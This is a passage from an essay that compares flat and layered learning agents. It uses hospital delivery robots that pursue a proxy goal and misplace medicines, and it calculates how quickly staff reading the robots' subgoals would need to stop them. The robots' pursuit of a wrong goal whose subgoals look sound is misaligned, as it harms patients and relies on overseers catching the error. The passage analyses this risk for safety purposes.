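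The case against a layered design is strongest when the controller learns only from rewards, in situations where a proxy goal earns as much reward as the intended one, and both layers train together. The controller then has no better information about the intended goal than a flat agent has, and its subgoals may not mean what they appear to mean. Frequent upgrades to the skills make this worse.

Many real agents will fall between these cases, with more capable skills but also subgoals that people can read. Whether the combination reduces harm depends on how quickly somebody notices a wrong goal. Suppose two robots have the same proxy goal and each attempts 100 deliveries a week in the new wards. By the earlier calculation, a flat robot with a reliability of 0.90 per action completes about 47 wrong deliveries a week, and a layered robot with a reliability of 0.99 completes about 76. If T is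 the time until somebody stops the robot, the layered one does less damage when

T_layered / T_flat < (0.90 / 0.99)⁵ ≈ 0.62

If the staff would take two weeks to notice that the flat robot was leaving medicines in the waiting room, they would have to stop the layered one within about 8.7 days to keep it from misplacing more. Somebody who read its subgoals every day could probably stop it in the first week. If nobody reads them, the layered robot will probably run as long as the flat one and misplace about 60% more medicines.
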